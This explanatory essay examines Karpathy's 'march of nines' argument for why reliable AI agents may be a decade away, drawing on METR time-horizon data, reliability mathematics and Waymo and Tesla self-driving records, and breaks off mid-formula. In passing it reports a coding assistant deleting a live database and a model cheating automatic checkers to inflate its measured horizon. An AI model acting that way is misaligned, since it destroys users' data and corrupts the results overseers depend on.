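# Karpathy's "march of nines" and the forecast that reliable AI agents are a decade away

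## What Karpathy said about reliability and agents

The "march of nines" is a phrase for the long work of turning a machine that usually performs into one that people can depend on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it in an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast to explain why driverless cars had taken so long. He had opened the interview with a forecast about AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or operating a web browser. He predicted that it would take about a decade before anyone could hire one like an employee.

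Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI. Elon Musk hired him away in 2017, and according to Electrek (2025), he ran Tesla's AI effort until 2022, including the neural networks for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. At the time of the interview he had a small education company, Eureka Labs. He has since joined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models (Baba Aissa, *« Je rejoins Anthropic »*, May 2026).

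Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. The name comes from the digits of the success rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. A system with success rate *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines.

| Nines | Success rate | Failures per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 100 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 |
| 5 | 99.999% | 0.1 (one in 100,000) |

The success rate hardly changes in the lower rows. Going from three nines to four removes nine out of every ten failures but adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the success rate, which nobody watching a demonstration could notice.

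### The argument from self-driving

In the transcript of Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy begins his case by recalling a demonstration drive around Palo Alto in "2014 or something like that", given by a friend at Waymo, Google's self-driving project. He says the car drove perfectly and he thought the technology was very close, but it still took a long time.

The demo-to-product gap, as Karpathy calls it, is the distance between a system that works in a demonstration and one that works whenever anyone uses it. The march of nines is his account of why closing that gap takes years. A demo that works 90% of the time has only its first nine. It still needs a second, third, fourth and fifth, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". The time goes into finding and fixing what he called "pockets of behavior that need patching", which keep appearing as the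 system is used in the real world. He said his team at Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years, though he didn't know the exact number, with more still to go.

Taken literally, the claim is that each equal amount of work divides the failure rate by ten. If a product needs five nines, a team with a 90% demo has done one fifth of the work, though the product looks nine-tenths finished to an onlooker. This is a good explanation of why demos mislead people, including Karpathy in that car. He says he is now "very unimpressed by demos", especially those prepared specially for the occasion. He considers a demo that the viewer can play with a little better.

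Karpathy offered no measurements to show that each nine takes the same amount of work, and the Tesla figure is weak evidence for it. Two or three nines in five years is one every twenty to thirty months, but he never said what counted as an attempt, and the number of nines depends on that. If trouble is equally likely on every mile, a car that drives 99% of its miles without trouble will complete only about 90% of its ten-mile trips without trouble, so it has two nines counted by mile and one counted by trip.

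Karpathy said the gap is especially large where "the cost of failure is too high", and that many tasks and jobs may not be like that. For those, one or two nines might be enough. People who repeat the slogan can easily leave out this condition.

Karpathy grouped production code with driving, because any mistake in software that runs a live service may open a security hole. His example was a leak of hundreds of millions of people's Social Security numbers. He thought the possible damage was "almost unbounded", whereas a driving error has a limited number of victims. By contrast, he regards vibe coding, his term for asking a model in plain English for a program and letting it write the code, as mostly fun, with little at stake when the program breaks.

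Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, and that a coding agent held to the same standard would be much harder to release. But an agent writes code without pause, so it would produce seven years' worth of output in far less than seven years. Karpathy agreed and said that general software engineering is in some ways "a much harder problem", because driving is one task among thousands, while software engineering has more places where things can go wrong.

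### Two reasons for a decade

Karpathy made the decade forecast in the first two minutes of the conversation and gave a different reason for it than the march of nines, which came up about an hour and three quarters in. Asked what would take so long, he replied that agents "just don't work" as colleagues. He said they weren't intelligent enough, weren't "multimodal enough" (they were weak at handling anything besides text), and were weak at using a computer. They also had no continual learning, so a user couldn't tell them something once and count on them to remember it.

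The two reasons have different implications for progress. A missing ability is a research problem that somebody might solve next year or in twenty years, and until then polishing doesn't help much. If an agent forgets its job between sessions, fixing more of its bugs won't get it to a second nine on a month-long assignment. The nines are the work that remains once the ability exists. A breakthrough in continual learning would therefore remove an item from Karpathy's list, but the work on reliability would remain. He treated the nines as support for his forecast, saying that his years at Tesla had reinforced his timelines.

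Neither reason explains why the forecast is ten years in particular. Patel asked Karpathy why he expected it to take a decade, rather than one year or fifty. Karpathy said this was his intuition, based on some 15 years of hearing people in the field make predictions and seeing how they turned out. The problems seemed tractable but difficult to him, and he said that when he averaged that out, "it just feels like a decade to me".

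By Karpathy's own account, the ten-year figure can't come from the history of self-driving either. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken ten years, Karpathy objected that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986 and that the job was still unfinished. He would call it finished when self-driving is so widespread that people no longer bother to get a licence. By that measure, it has already taken nearly forty years.

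### The nanochat experience

Karpathy had recent experience with coding agents. A day or two before the interview, he had released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every step of building a small ChatGPT-like system. It had taken him a little over a month, and he had tried Claude Code and Codex on it. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes a post in which Karpathy called the agents "net unhelpful".

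Karpathy described one failure in detail. Nanochat trains on eight graphics processors at once, which have to combine their results at each step. Most programmers would use a standard PyTorch component for this, but Karpathy had deliberately written his own routine. The models kept pushing him towards the standard component anyway. They also wrapped his code in error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions. He said they had absorbed too much of the usual way of doing things from the internet and could not take in a code base that departed from it.

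The agents did well on boilerplate, such as the code that generates a report. They also helped Karpathy rewrite a component in Rust, a programming language he knew less well. He fully understood the Python version and had tests to check the result against. For most of the project, though, he settled on autocomplete, typing the first few letters in the right place and letting the model finish.

This is one programmer's judgment of one deliberately unusual project, using the models of autumn 2025. It bears mainly on the first of his two reasons, because a model that misreads the whole design of a program has a gap in understanding, which is a different problem from doing a task correctly 99 times and failing on the hundredth. Karpathy still drew a conclusion about timelines from it. Patel remarked that stories of rapid AI takeoff rely on AI automating AI research, and that models seemed worst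 at this sort of work. Karpathy agreed that this was part of why his timelines were longer, saying models were "not very good at code that has never been written before". His view of coding agents changed within months.

### What he meant by an agent

Karpathy coined the phrase "decade of agents" in response to several people in the industry who had declared 2025 the "year of agents". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, names Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as one of them. Whether Karpathy is right depends heavily on what counts as an agent.

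Karpathy told Patel to think of an agent as "an employee or an intern that you would hire to work with you". The practical test is when a manager would give the work to Claude or Codex instead of the person now doing it. In a post on X that Fortune (2025) quoted, he wrote that he wanted a tool that makes fewer assumptions and asks him when it is unsure, as a decent junior colleague would.

The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only a day before he heard the interview, and he immediately saw that he and Karpathy were defining agents differently. For Willison, an agent is a model running tools in a loop. The model calls a tool, for example to run a program, gets the result back, and calls another until the task is finished. Willison said good coding agents of this kind were "here already" in October 2025, but he agreed that agents as Karpathy defined them were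 definitely not arriving that year.

The disagreement was smaller than the two slogans suggest. Karpathy called the early agents "extremely impressive" and used them daily. But the definitions require very different levels of reliability. A tool that runs in a loop while a programmer reads its output can be useful at one nine (90% reliability) or even less, because the programmer catches the failures. An agent meant to work like an employee is of little use if someone has to check everything it does. Karpathy's forecast of a decade is about this second kind of agent, so strong sales of the first kind don't refute it.

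### Earlier versions of the argument

Musk used the phrase years before the podcast, on Tesla's earnings call of 22 July 2020, when Karpathy ran the company's AI work. He said that once the car could handle lights, stops and turns there would be "a long March of Nines", with a "massive amount of work" for each order of magnitude of reliability. He also said he was "very confident" that full self-driving would be functionally complete by the end of that year (Rev, *Tesla Q2 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2020). In 2025 Karpathy said outright that each nine takes the same amount of work, which Musk had not said on the call.

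The ten-year figure for agents is older than the podcast too. Karpathy gave it in a talk to agent builders at a hackathon at AGI House, which The AI Daily Brief's *OpenAI Leader Says "Work on AI Agents!"* (2023) covered as recent news on 26 June 2023. He described World of Bits, a project he had joined at OpenAI in 2016, which tried to train agents to book flights and order food with a keyboard and mouse. He said it failed because the technology wasn't ready, and that in hindsight the team should have been building language models. Yan's *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products* quotes his more general lesson that some problems are easy to imagine and demo but very hard to turn into products, and that turning self-driving into a product "takes a decade". Karpathy said agents were another such problem, and that anyone starting on them should be prepared to stay for ten years.

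That talk still circulates as news. In 2026 the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn presented it as Karpathy's latest thinking, in *Karpathy最新Agent观点*. The date matters because ten years from June 2023 ends in 2033, while ten years from October 2025 ends in 2035. The forecast date moved later by about as much time as had passed between the two remarks, though it would be unfair to call this a missed deadline, because the 2023 remark was partly advice about commitment.

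Karpathy used the phrase "decade of agents" in June 2025 in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk at Y Combinator's AI Startup School, an event for students. He also told the story of the Waymo ride there, saying that it took place in 2013 and lasted about thirty minutes, on highways and streets, with no human intervention. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) reproduces a slide from the talk that describes the gap between a demo and a product as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In many programming languages, *any* returns true if at least one item in a list passes a test, and *all* only if every item does. One good drive is enough to satisfy *any*, but no finite number of nines strictly satisfies *all*, so a real product has to settle for some number of them.

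The June talk contains a second example of the gap between demo and product, one that the march of nines explains poorly. Karpathy had vibe coded MenuGen, an app that turns a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. It ran on his laptop within hours, but making it a real service took another week. He spent that week on logins, payments, a domain name and deployment, mostly clicking through other companies' web pages, and none of it on lowering a failure rate. Little was at stake if the app failed. Turning a demo into a product evidently involves routine chores as well as reliability work, and a better computer-using agent might take over the chores.

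He closed that talk by describing a more gradual change than the headline forecast suggests. He said software should have an "autonomy slider", a setting for how much the user hands over to the machine, from completing a line of code to changing a whole project unsupervised. He advised the students to build products that work at low autonomy, where a person checks each small step. He expected the slider to move toward more autonomy over roughly the next ten years.

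## Does each nine cost the same?

If each nine takes the same amount of work *c*, as Karpathy claims, then the failure rate after work *W* is 10^(−*W*/*c*). But each nine might instead take as much work as all the earlier ones together, which would double the total each time, or it might take ten times as much as the one before. The table gives the total work under each rule, counting the first nine as one unit.

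| Nines reached | Equal cost | Doubling total | Tenfold cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 111 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1,111 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 11,111 |

Karpathy's rule is the most optimistic of the three. Under it, a 90% demo is a fifth of the way to five nines. The same demo is only a sixteenth of the way if the total work doubles with each nine, and less than 0.01% of the way if each nine takes ten times as much work as the last. In the tenfold case, the failure rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the total work, so a team has to double all the work it has done so far to halve its failures.

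Engineers who keep online services running tend to quote the tenfold rule. *10x/9 Rule*, a post on setting reliability targets, says each added nine makes a system ten times more reliable and "also 10x more expensive". Its writer doubted the rule at first but found that it matched experience. *Service Reliability Mathematics* gives the same figure for engineering effort, because going from 99.9% to 99.99% often takes a new architecture. Google's *Embracing Risk* warns that one improvement in reliability may cost 100 times as much as the previous one.

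These are practitioners' rules of thumb, not backed by data. They also concern uptime, the share of time a service is available, which engineers increase partly by adding spare machines. But if an agent misreads an instruction, a spare copy will probably misread it too. The engineers' experience is a reason to doubt the equal-cost rule, but it doesn't show what a nine costs for an agent.

All three rules describe how much work each nine takes, but how long it takes also depends on how fast the work gets done. Suppose each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, but the effort going into the problem also grows tenfold every three years. Each nine then takes about three years, and progress looks steady to the people involved. Karpathy's memory of two or three nines in five years at Tesla fits this explanation as well as it fits his own. If each nine instead takes the same amount of work,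 and coding agents speed up the repairs, the nines would come faster and faster.

### Long tasks and time horizons

An agent needs more nines for longer tasks. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to go right, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time, and at 99.99%, about 99% of the time. To finish a task with ten times as many steps equally often, an agent needs roughly one more nine per step.

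Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and recover, so measurements are better than multiplication here. The best-known ones come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes.

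The horizon has grown exponentially. In a January 2026 revision with more long tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest. This uncertainty affects the trend less than it does the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

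*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements in November 2026, with evidence from public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models do worse where success takes judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

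### From the horizon to the nines

An agent at its 50% horizon fails half the time, so its reliability there is less than a third of a nine. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher success rates. His constant-hazard model assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, so an agent that completes a task half the time will complete one twice as long a quarter of the time. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds with probability *p* on tasks of length *T* × ln *p* / ln 0.5.

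Under this model, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 90% of the time on tasks of about 1.8 hours, 99% on tasks of 10 minutes, and 99.9% on tasks of one minute. This helps explain how an agent can astonish programmers and still do an employee's job poorly.

Above 90%, each further nine divides the usable task length by about ten. For a task of fixed length, one more nine therefore requires a horizon about ten times as long, which is 3.3 doublings. That takes 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven. For the 1.8-hour task, going from one nine to five nines would take between 4.5 and 8 years.

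So if the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, nines arrive at equal intervals of time, much as Karpathy described, but his claim was about the work each nine takes. AI companies have put more money and computing power into their models each year, so a later doubling may well take much more of both than an earlier one. Doublings also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

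METR also publishes 80% horizons, so the model can be tested. If the hazard is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard | 80% horizon from METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
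| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours |

All six models fall short of the prediction, with METR's 80% horizons a quarter to a tenth as long as its 50% horizons. The individual numbers are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 at 50% runs from 5 to 61 hours, and METR calls anything above 16 hours unreliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the older set of tasks. Still, all six models miss in the same direction, and agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would make them.

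Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a reanalysis of METR's data in which the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task and falls as the task proceeds. The reanalysis uses a Weibull curve, which adds one number, *k*, to the constant-hazard model. The risk stays constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is less than 1. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and the estimate for humans is 0.37.

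A *k* of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 6.6 times shorter than the 50% one, well within the range that METR found. The agent with the 12-hour horizon would now reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about half an hour, and 99% on tasks of 37 seconds. Each further nine still takes the same amount of time as the last, but that time is much longer than before, at 5.5 doublings of the horizon, or about 22 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

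The 37-second estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. He calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The decline in hazard is disputed. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't establish it. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the risky ones cause most of the failures at short lengths, and the safe ones supply most of the successes at long lengths. The pooled curve then looks like a falling hazard even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising.

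Repeated runs of the same task can help tell these cases apart. For five leading models on METR's older tasks, Zhao's estimates are evidence against a hazard that falls on average, under some assumptions the data can't verify. On the newer tasks, the answer depends on how METR got its human times. Either the risk rises as agents get further into a task, or the time a task takes humans is a loose guide to how difficult it is for agents. Experiments that vary the length of one task could settle which explanation is right.

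### What repeated runs show

An agent with a 90% success rate might fail at each kind of task one time in ten, or it might always succeed at nine kinds of task and always fail at a tenth. A manager can work around the second agent's failures by giving the tenth kind of task to somebody else.

In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a calculation by Nguyen and Fithian that every run had the same outcome in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Much of what looks like bad luck is therefore a fixed inability to do certain tasks, which fits Karpathy's point about missing abilities better than his march of nines.

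In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure reliability separately from ability. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks with twelve metrics. They repeated tasks to see whether results varied, reworded instructions, made tools fail, and compared the agents' stated confidence with their results. They also recorded how often agents broke rules and how much harm this could do, but left both out of the overall score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose while overall reliability hardly improved, and the major companies' models all scored about the same.

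This is the most direct evidence that nines don't come automatically with ability, though the score doesn't count nines. One component, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. If it improves from 10% to 50% on a task, its score on that task drops from 0.64 to zero, even though it has become more useful. Another component rewards taking similar steps on every run, which matters to an auditor but may not matter to a customer who got the right answer. The reliability score can therefore stay flat while the failure rate falls.

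### Buying nines with retries

If an agent works 90% of the time, three independent tries will all fail only once in 1,000. With a perfect checker to pick out any success, running the agent three times therefore gives three nines of reliability. Each nine would then take the same amount of work, as in Karpathy's rule, but that work would be only one more run.

Retries don't help with tasks the agent can never do. Suppose such tasks account for half of its 10% failure rate. Retries soon remove nearly all the other failures, but the success rate can't rise above 95% however many runs the user pays for. Some tasks also don't allow a second attempt. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database, and running it again wouldn't have restored the data.

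The checker matters just as much. Suppose it approves every correct answer but also lets through one wrong answer in ten. About 1.1% of the approved answers will then be wrong, even with unlimited retries, so the checker adds only one nine. Automatic checkers can also be cheated. METR (2026) estimated one model's horizon at about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

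Software tests and computer-checked proofs come much closer to the ideal checker, and retries there can greatly improve reliability. Under the right conditions, a system doesn't even need a checker. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A system needs more than six nines of reliability on each move to have even a 50% chance of doing that.

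MAKER has separate agents vote on each move, sampling until one answer has a large enough lead. It discards suspicious responses to limit errors that several agents might share. After the first three rounds, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, so the extra rounds needed to add nines on this task took little computation.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well because it is already divided into tiny steps, each with a definite right answer. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Voting on the next move helps less when the agents all misunderstand the system in the same way. For work that people can divide into small steps with clear answers, MAKER is a strong reason to expect reliability sooner than the horizon figures imply.

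### The cost of proof

Each additional nine takes about ten times as many trials to demonstrate, however easy it is to achieve. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks (three nines), a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fails exactly once in 1,000 would still pass that test about 5% of the time. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total. Four nines take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and five nines take about 300,000.

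By comparison, a METR evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs and typically takes at least a week or two. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The problem is far worse for an agent meant to work like an employee. If each assignment would take a person a month, 3,000 of them come to 250 years of human work.

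Repairs also require more trials as faults get rarer. Engineers can't fix a fault they have never seen, and one that occurs once in 10,000 tasks takes about 10,000 tasks to appear. A popular product gets those trials from its users. At four nines, a service that handles a million tasks a day still produces 100 failures a day, which gives engineers plenty to work on. The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work is therefore most plausible for products that can go on sale early and whose failures do little harm. A company building driverless cars can't leave fatal faults for its customers to find, so it has to gather its evidence through test driving.

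## What self-driving cars show

Karpathy based the march of nines on self-driving cars, so their record should show steady tenfold gains in reliability if any field's does. Public data include dates and miles but not the amount of work behind them, so they can show only whether progress was steady over time. The answer also depends on the definition of failure, which can put a Waymo car's per-mile reliability in 2026 anywhere from two nines to eight.

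| Failure | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo's nines per mile | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote help | 4,900 | 2.3 | – |
| Collision of any kind | 6.0 | 5.2 | – |
| Crash with a reported injury | 0.67 | 6.2 | 3.77 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 8.0 | 0.21 |

The first two rows come from California data for the third quarter of 2026, which Hubbard (2026) analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The other two come from Waymo's own safety figures for five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The cars stopped for remote help about four times per 100 rides, so the same cars have only about 1.4 nines when reliability is measured per ride.

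### Did the nines arrive steadily?

California has the longest public series of data on disengagements, the times when a safety driver took over or the system handed back control. The state requires companies that test self-driving cars to report them each year. Google's cars, later Waymo's, went about 1,200 miles between disengagements in the first report, for 2015, and nearly 30,000 in 2020, a gain of 1.4 nines in five years. In 2021 the distance fell to about 8,000 miles.

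The cars probably didn't get four times worse in a year. Waymo was expanding in San Francisco at the time, and harder streets produce more takeovers. Companies also choose their own routes and have a lot of discretion over which takeovers to report, and nervous safety drivers sometimes take over when the software is driving well. The reports are reasonable evidence of large early gains, but they're too crude to show whether each nine took as long as the last.

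Crashes are a better measure. Over 271 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That is a gain of about three-quarters of a nine for injury crashes and 1.3 nines for the more serious ones. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and outsiders can download the data. The human benchmark excludes freeways.

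The recent figures show no tenfold gain. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in Waymo's analysis at 170 million miles, and it was still 82% at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. If the newest 100 million miles had been ten times safer than the earlier ones, the overall reduction would have risen to about 88%. The reduction in serious-injury crashes did improve, from 92% to 94% and then 95%, but at the current human benchmark, all three percentages correspond to about three crashes. Waymo's cars seem to have driven the last 100 million miles without another serious-injury crash, and cars that hadn't improved at all would have about a one-in-six chance of doing the same.

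The injury figure may have stalled partly because a careful driver can't prevent every crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In front-to-rear collisions, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, and these collisions now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Many are presumably other drivers running into the back of a Waymo car, and improving Waymo's software won't reduce those tenfold.

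Deaths are too rare to tell us much yet about the safety of self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the think tank RAND, calculates that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurred, they would need about 435 million miles. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about forty years at the four million miles a week that Waymo now drives.

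### Driving in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). It operates in 15 American cities, up from six metropolitan areas in February (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its fleet is about 4,000 cars, and it reportedly wants five times as many within 14 months (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

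None of these cars currently takes passengers on a freeway without a human driver. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and the company paused freeway rides everywhere else. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101. Another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already stopped its freeway service in May over similar incidents, made corrections, and gradually resumed service from late July. The incidents on Highway 101 caused no collision or injury, so a count of crashes would not include them.

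Tesla is much further behind. It announced driverless rides across the Austin area in June (The News International, *Tesla officially rolls out first driverless robotaxis in Austin*, 2026). By early September its cars had driven a million miles with no supervisor inside, up from 380,000 in late July (James, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, 2026). It had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs, which are two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals (Xinhua, *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin*, 2026).

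Waymo (2023) reported on its own first million driverless miles in February 2023, so by mileage Tesla is about three and a half years behind. A million miles is too few to compare Tesla's safety with that of human drivers, who in Austin would have about three injury crashes over that distance and probably no serious ones.

In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said self-driving was "nowhere near done" and that very few driverless cars were on the road. It is still nowhere near done by his standard, which is that people stop bothering to get a licence. He also thought Tesla had the more scalable approach and that the industry would become more like Tesla. That may still happen, but Waymo has done nearly all the scaling so far.

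Karpathy called Waymo's service uneconomical, and the public accounts are consistent with that. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong). These figures can't settle whether a ride pays for itself, because the division includes other businesses and a company opening in new cities will lose money even if its established ones do well. In California, though, 47.9% of Waymo's miles that quarter had no rider aboard, up from 41.1% the quarter before (Hubbard).

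His third point was that Waymo had only moved the driver out of sight, because remote staff help the cars. He admitted he knew little about the details, and the California figures suggest he overstated the point. Waymo's remote team helped 161,824 times in the quarter, about once every 200 miles, or 73 times an hour across the state. If each case took five minutes, which is a guess, six people would be busy on average. The real staff must be larger to cover peaks, but this is far from one hidden driver per car. But the rate per mile didn't fall between the second and third quarters, so the need for help is growing along with the fleet.

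### Patel's objections to the analogy

Patel doubted that AI agents would have to develop as slowly as self-driving cars did. He said much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle something unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down another road. Language models and similar models that can read images now provide this "for free". Moving an AI into a new kind of work might therefore be like moving a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

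Karpathy wasn't sure how much developers get from language models without further work. He agreed that the models have a more general intelligence than driving software, but said they were still fallible and had many gaps to fill. Waymo's rapid spread to new cities during the year fits Patel's comparison. Its freeway trouble fits Karpathy's view better, because its cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles and still kept making the same kind of mistake for months after Waymo had tried to correct it.

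Patel also objected that the costs differ. Each additional robotaxi requires a whole car, while another session with a language model costs little, and a company can spread the cost of training over all its users. Karpathy readily agreed, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical and that he would expect the industry to adapt much faster. This was his largest concession, and it makes driving a weaker guide to how fast agents will spread once they work. It matters less for how long they take to become reliable, because every copy of an agent has the same faults.

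Karpathy added that society also has to adapt. He asked what the equivalents would be of insurance, legal liability, hidden remote workers, and the people who disable a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it.

Patel also pointed out that a car has to react at once, so it may have to run a much smaller model than an agent doing office work can use. He guessed that the car's model has tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expected that serving knowledge work at scale would also constrain speed.

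The last objection, which Patel attributed to other people, is that self-driving cars took so long because their mistakes can kill people, which isn't true of most software. Karpathy answered that production software has more places to go wrong and could do almost unbounded harm, though he exempted a lot of vibe coding.

### Two readings of the record

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks self-driving already works and is spreading slowly. He compares it to Covid-19 in January 2020, when the virus was spreading exponentially but hadn't yet reached most people. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, and he cited forecasts of roughly 500,000 by the end of 2025 and perhaps 1.5 million by the end of 2026.

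Growth has been slower than that. Waymo reported more than 400,000 weekly rides in February 2026 and more than half a million in November, about a third of the second forecast. Weekly rides multiplied by 2.5 in the eight months to April 2025, then grew by about 60% over the next ten months and 25% over the nine after that. The freeway pause slowed growth, and a fleet of 20,000 cars could speed it up again, but growth since early 2025 doesn't look steadily exponential.

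The opposite reading is that driving is far from solved, and that this counts against the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Karpathy defines AGI as AI that does any economically valuable task at human level or better. On this reading, if current methods were about to master every job, they should already have mastered driving, which has had years of money, talent and data. Deep learning still handles rare situations badly. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and General Motors gave up on its Cruise robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo keeps its cars to areas it has mapped in detail and needs people to help them.

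Parts of this case have also weakened over the past year. It relied heavily on Tesla's failure to produce a driverless car despite having more driving data than anyone, and Tesla now has a small driverless service. The inference from driving to AGI is also weak if Patel is right about model size, because the performance of a small model in a car is little evidence of what a very large one can do in a data centre. The freeway incidents are better evidence for the pessimists. If the cars can't generalise from one set of construction cones to the next, agents may well have the same problem with unfamiliar work. But the pessimists will lose their best current example if Waymo solves the problem in a few months with better training.

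### How many nines a job needs

A rough calculation shows why jobs differ so much. Suppose a person fails at a task with probability *h* and an agent with probability *a*. The agent saves *B* dollars each time, a failure that nobody catches costs *L* dollars, and someone catches and undoes a share *c* of failures at no cost. Using the agent pays if

*a* < *h* + *B* / ((1 − *c*) × *L*).

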